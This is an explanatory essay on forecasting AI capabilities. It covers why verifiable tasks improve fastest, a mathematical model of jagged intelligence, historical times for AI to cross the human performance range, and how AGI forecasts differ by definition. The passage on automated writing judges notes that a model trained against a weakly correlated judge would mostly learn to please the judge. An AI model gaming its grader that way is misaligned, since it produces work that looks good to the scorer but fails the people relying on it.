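When a model's answers can be compared with correct ones, it can learn to solve problems without anyone explaining how. It can discover methods that its developers don't know, so training can take it past human experts. A poem has no correct answer to compare it with, so a model has to learn to write poetry mostly from imitation, or from skills that happen to carry over from other training.

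Willison (2025) quoted Karpathy's post on 16 November 2025, so later results are a fair test of its predictions. Some fit much better than others:

| Task | Can a program score it cheaply? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with definite answers | Yes | 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 in September 2026 |
| Contest programming | Yes | First place in both 2026 AtCoder finals |
| Literary writing | No | Experts preferred people's work to that of prompted models, but not fine-tuned ones |
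| Persuasion | No, it takes time and human participants | AI outperformed elite debaters in typed conversations |
| Chess by general-purpose models | Yes | Far below the best humans |
| Reading analogue clocks | Yes | About half right in early 2026 |

Mathematics and programming clearly fit the theory. Persuasion fits it badly, because models overtook the debaters even though developers can't run millions of conversations with real people and measure whose opinions change. Much of the models' lead comes from their speed and the length of their replies, neither of which depends on practice with a score.

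General-purpose models remain much weaker at chess than at mathematics, even though a program can start a new game instantly, play millions of them and determine who won. A summary of Karpathy's talk on xskill lists games among the tasks that improve quickly because they can be repeated and scored this way. Models are also weak at reading clocks, although a simple program can draw unlimited clock faces and label each with the correct time.

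Karpathy answers that a task must be checkable and AI companies must care about it. They care about programming because customers pay for it, whereas anyone who wants a strong chess program can already download Stockfish. Queen, the small language model whose chess improved sharply once researchers trained it for the game, supports this.

The extra condition makes the theory more plausible but harder to test. Without a separate record of where companies put their effort, anyone can explain slow progress on a checkable task by saying that companies didn't care about it. The condition also means that to predict which abilities will improve next, forecasters also have to predict what AI companies will find profitable.

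Karpathy expects people to eventually make almost everything checkable to some extent, and suggests that a panel of language models could judge writing. O'Reilly's *Software 2.0 Means Verifiable AI* warns that verification might be harder than training the models. For example, in *Shared Worlds, Private Minds*, an automated judge's scores for style and creativity had a correlation of 0.38 with readers' scores. If that figure is right and scores follow a bell curve, the story the judge scored highest out of 100 would be about 2.5 standard deviations above average on the judge's scale, but only about one on the readers'. Training a model against such a judge would mostly teach it to produce what the judge scores highly.

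### Why success may not carry over to a similar task

Karpathy's theory compares whole subjects, but models are also uneven within a subject. The economist Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, offers a simple mathematical account. Imagine all tasks arranged along a line, with similar tasks close together. An AI system has the right answers at scattered points and estimates the answers in between. The correct answer wanders randomly as one moves along the line, so the system's estimates are less reliable far from a known point. If a task lies at distance a from the known point on one side and b from the known point on the other, the expected squared error is

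error = ab / (a + b)

Suppose the known points are at 0, 2 and 10. The system makes no error at 2, but its expected error is 0.5 at 1, 1.5 at 4 and 2 at 6. Someone who saw the system succeed at 2 but didn't know where the known points were would have little idea how it would do at 4.

Gans compares an AI system to a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres, where longer spans are more dangerous. The average span is 5 metres, but a walker covers 80 per cent of the distance on long spans, so the average weighted by distance is 6.8 metres. Users likewise run into large gaps more often than a simple average of the gaps suggests. Doubling the number of supports shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but the walker still covers 80 per cent of the distance on the longer ones. In this model, larger AI systems make smaller errors but remain just as uneven.

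That doesn't mean that the failures stay equally common. A user who can tolerate gaps up to a length g cares about the share of tasks that fall in longer ones. With known points scattered at random at an average density of λ, Gans's assumptions make this share

(1 + λg) × e^(−λg)

When λg is 1, 74 per cent of tasks fall in gaps that are too long. Doubling the density reduces the share to 41 per cent, a second doubling to 9 per cent, and a third to 0.3 per cent. The pattern of strengths and weaknesses keeps the same shape throughout, but after the third doubling the user hardly notices it.

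In One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI*, Ethan Mollick, who helped coin the term "jagged frontier", describes a disagreement with Tomas Pueyo. Pueyo expects AI to improve so fast that it will surpass people even at the tasks it is relatively bad at. Mollick thinks the jaggedness may be severe enough that very capable systems never quite cover everything people do. Gans's formula supports Pueyo's view as long as training adds known points everywhere, but it supports Mollick's if some regions get none, which roughly fits Mollick's description of models' inability to remember new tasks permanently.

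Gans chose randomly wandering answers to keep the mathematics simple. His model also places tasks along a line, which real tasks don't follow. It explains how nearby tasks can produce such different results, but it can't predict how long any particular gap will last.

### How long AI takes to cross the human range

Forecasters also want to know how long a system takes to go from beginner to the best human level. AI Impacts, a project that studies the history of AI progress, has estimated this for several tasks. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) starts with a program from 1957 that played at about beginner level and ends in 2006, when the engine Rybka's rating passed the highest ever achieved by a person. The series includes these cases:

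| Task | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above the best human, 2006 | About 49 |
| English draughts | Beginner, about 1956 | Above the best human, 1994 | About 38 |
| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Above the best human, 2017 | More than 30 |
| StarCraft | Beginner, 1998 | High professional level, 2018 | About 20 |
| Detecting diabetic eye disease | Just below expert, 1996 | About expert level, 2016 | 20 |
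| Classifying ImageNet photographs | Untrained person, 2012 | Trained person, 2015 | 3 |

The dates when programs entered the human range are often guesses. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) says that programs reached beginner level some time before 1961. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies partly on informed estimates because early Go programs rarely played in tournaments and so had no ratings. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* notes that for some tasks testers compared programs only with experts, so there is no record of when the programs passed the average person.

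The end points differ as well. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) labels the last stage "superhuman", but the evidence is AlphaStar's win over a strong professional who had finished about 13th in that year's championship standings. Nobody classifies photographs competitively, so the trained person in AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) was the better of two annotators who had practised. Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* says that progress took around ten years but gives dates 20 years apart.

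Recent crossings look much faster. Margondai and colleagues find that AI has repeatedly gone from well below expert level to expert level or above in one to two years. In late 2023, experts scored 65 per cent and the best model 39 per cent on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Models overtook the experts within about a year. Part of the difference is that these crossings start higher than AI Impacts' beginner level. But in chess, even progress from master level to beyond the best human was slow. In 1983 Belle became the first program to earn a master's rating, and Rybka passed the best human 23 years later.

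Two other features of the comparison make recent progress look faster than it was. Chess is timed from the first complete program, but GPQA is timed from the test's publication, decades after researchers began trying to make computers answer questions. A list of completed crossings also leaves out slow ones still under way, such as housework by robots. Margondai and colleagues give less weight to the many crossings that AI companies reported themselves.

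*Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* puts groups of people and AI models on one scale derived from Epoch's index. On technical and scientific tests, it estimates that models passed average people in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and specialists in 2025. It forecasts that they will reach the top human performers in October 2027, with a 95 per cent interval from May 2027 to March 2028.

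The scale puts average people at 0.55, specialists at 2.54 and top performers at 4.53. The gap between specialists and top performers is as large as the gap between average people and specialists, which models covered in about three years. The forecast's narrow interval reflects uncertainty about the trend, but probably not the possibility that the trend will stop or that the sparse human data put people in the wrong places on the scale. The forecast covers only technical and scientific skills, so a model could reach the top of the scale and still fail at ordinary tasks.

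### When ten abilities have to arrive

Using a forecast date for one ability to predict when general intelligence will arrive requires an assumption about the other abilities. Suppose a definition requires ten abilities, and each has a 90 per cent chance of arriving by a given year. If they arrive independently, the chance of having all ten by then is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent. If they always arrive together, the chance is 90 per cent. If their arrival times follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, it is about 60 per cent.

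If AI has a 50 per cent chance of gaining each of ten abilities, its chance of gaining all ten is 50 per cent if they arrive together but about 0.1 per cent if they are independent. The ratio between these two chances grows as each ability becomes less likely. Two forecasters could therefore agree on the chance of each ability and still disagree widely about the chance of general intelligence.

The common-factor studies don't show which assumption is right, because they compare models with one another and not with a human standard. The history of narrow systems suggests that AI will overtake people at different tasks on widely spaced dates, since AI Impacts' dates for chess and Go are 11 years apart. General-purpose models probably bring the dates closer together, because a single larger training run can improve many abilities at once.

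AI systems still improve at different rates in different domains. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found no domain in which progress was clearly slower than exponential, but it estimated that the time horizon of Tesla's self-driving system was doubling only about 0.6 times a year. METR's recent software measurements imply about three doublings a year. At those rates, going from one-hour tasks to 40-hour tasks would take less than two years for software and nearly nine for driving. METR suggested that horizons of seconds or minutes might grow towards days or weeks within five years, but at the self-driving rate a one-minute horizon would grow to only eight minutes in that time.

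### What the current forecasts require

Published forecasts for "AGI" and similar milestones describe very different systems:

| Forecast, all from 2026 | What the system must do | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, April | Replace all the human programmers at a company developing AGI | About 2028 to 2030, depending on the forecaster |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI", July | Pass four specified tests | August 2028 |
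| Metaculus, "first general AI system", July | Pass a harder set of tests, one involving a robot | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May | Outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters, if it happens before 2100 |

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts when AI will reach a milestone it calls an "automated coder". An AI system could reach this milestone by excelling at programming without excelling at law, teaching or fiction, so the predicted date isn't a forecast of general intelligence under any broad definition.

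Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, uses more varied tests with a lower standard, and none of them requires expert work. To count as weakly general, a single system must pass a text-only Turing test, answer at least 90 per cent of a set of questions about what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, beat three quarters of test-takers on the mathematics section of the SAT, and learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge within the equivalent of 100 hours of play. The date on which a system qualifies also depends on somebody organising the tests, and the Loebner Prize, the contest on which this Turing test is based, hasn't run since 2019.

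Metaculus's more demanding question adds broad examinations, programming problems, the assembly of a complicated model car and a two-hour Turing test that includes images and sound. Forecasters on the site place the two milestones about four years apart. The two groups of forecasters overlap but aren't identical, so this gap is a rough estimate of how much the change of definition shifts the forecast.

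The Forecasting Research Institute's definition covers all occupations except physical work and sets the standard near the top of each. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* also differs by reporting medians that assume most of its panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The panel gave that an 80 per cent chance, and the median date if it happens is 2050. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore half of 80 per cent, or roughly 40 per cent, and it doesn't reach one half until later.

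The medians run from 2028 to 2050, a spread of 22 years. Groups that use the same definition can largely agree. The institute's experts and superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting other events, are only three years apart. But definitions can't explain the whole spread, because the panels also contain different people. Metaculus users' forecast is 18 years earlier than that of the institute's experts, even though the Metaculus definition requires a system that can assemble a model car and the institute's requires no physical tasks.

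Better evidence comes from a single 2023 survey in which Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers about different milestones. The combined forecasts gave machines an even chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and an even chance of being able to fully automate every occupation by 2116. These dates are 69 years apart even though the two conditions are very similar, since an occupation is made of tasks. Wording alone can therefore move a forecast by more than the spread in the table.

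Forecasts also have a poor record, with some too early and others too late. Simon and Newell were about 30 years too early on chess. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat people at Go, and it took about 20. The researchers in Grace's survey moved their date for machines that could do every task from 2060 to 2047 in a single year. The Forecasting Research Institute says recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

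Opinion on AGI timelines swung again this year. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin recalls preparing an explanation of why people's timelines were getting longer just as they began to shorten sharply. He notes that in October 2025 Karpathy dismissed AI agents as "slop" and said they would need another decade. Karpathy said in his Sequoia talk that two months later he could no longer remember when he had last corrected a model's code. His experience shows how quickly the evidence behind such a forecast can go out of date, though it doesn't disprove the ten-year forecast, which was about much more than code.

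### The weakest ability and the strongest

Mollick argues for watching the weakest ability, because a system is only as useful as its worst component and small gaps can stop it from taking over a job. In one study, researchers used GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update 12 systematic reviews of medical evidence in two days, work that would normally take about 12 person-years. The system was more accurate than human reviewers, but it couldn't open supplementary files or email authors for unpublished data. These problems caused less than 1 per cent of the errors, yet people still had to handle them.

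The same argument explains why progress can be sudden. Mollick notes that AI companies concentrate on whatever is holding their systems back, as they did with mathematics, and that removing one obstacle can make several abilities usable at once. For example, language models could already plan a good set of slides, but poor image generation limited the result until Google released Nano Banana Pro. A system's last weakness can therefore persist for a long time and still disappear abruptly.

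The opposing view is that strength in AI research matters more than any weakness, because an AI that is good enough at it can help to supply whatever abilities are missing. Morris and colleagues hold that a system's lowest abilities determine its level of AGI, but they also point out that especially strong programming and other research skills could lead to rapid self-improvement. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress before 2030 will accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research, though they find a slowdown plausible too.

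There is already some evidence of acceleration, including METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. But AI's research ability is itself uneven. *When AI Designs AI* (2026) had AI agents design machine-learning methods for six tasks, with 12 configurations on each. Ten of the 72 attempts matched or beat the best human method, eight of them on a single task, GoEmotions. On ETTh1, a forecasting dataset, the best agent's error was 34.7 per cent higher than the best human method's. All six tasks are scored automatically, but that wasn't enough for the agents to match the best human methods consistently. Each attempt requires training and testing a new method, so practice takes much more computation than it does in arithmetic.

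A bottleneck within research would also limit the acceleration, as it does in software development. If running experiments and deciding what to try next take up half of a research project's time, even instant programming could at most double its speed.

How much sooner a missing ability would arrive if research sped up depends on what the ability needs. If it needs ten years of research at the present pace, it would take one year with research going ten times as fast. If five of those ten years were spent waiting for robots to gather experience or patients to complete a trial, it would still take five and a half years.

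The two views are compatible. If general intelligence is defined as having every ability on a list, it arrives when the last ability does, and automated research can only bring that date forward. How far forward depends largely on whether AI research needs the missing ability. If models can't remember what they learned last month or judge which ideas are worth testing, people have to keep doing those parts of the research, which slows the work of fixing these weaknesses. Clumsiness with a mop doesn't slow research in this way, so AI could help to fix it much sooner, although someone would still have to build the robots and test them in real kitchens.
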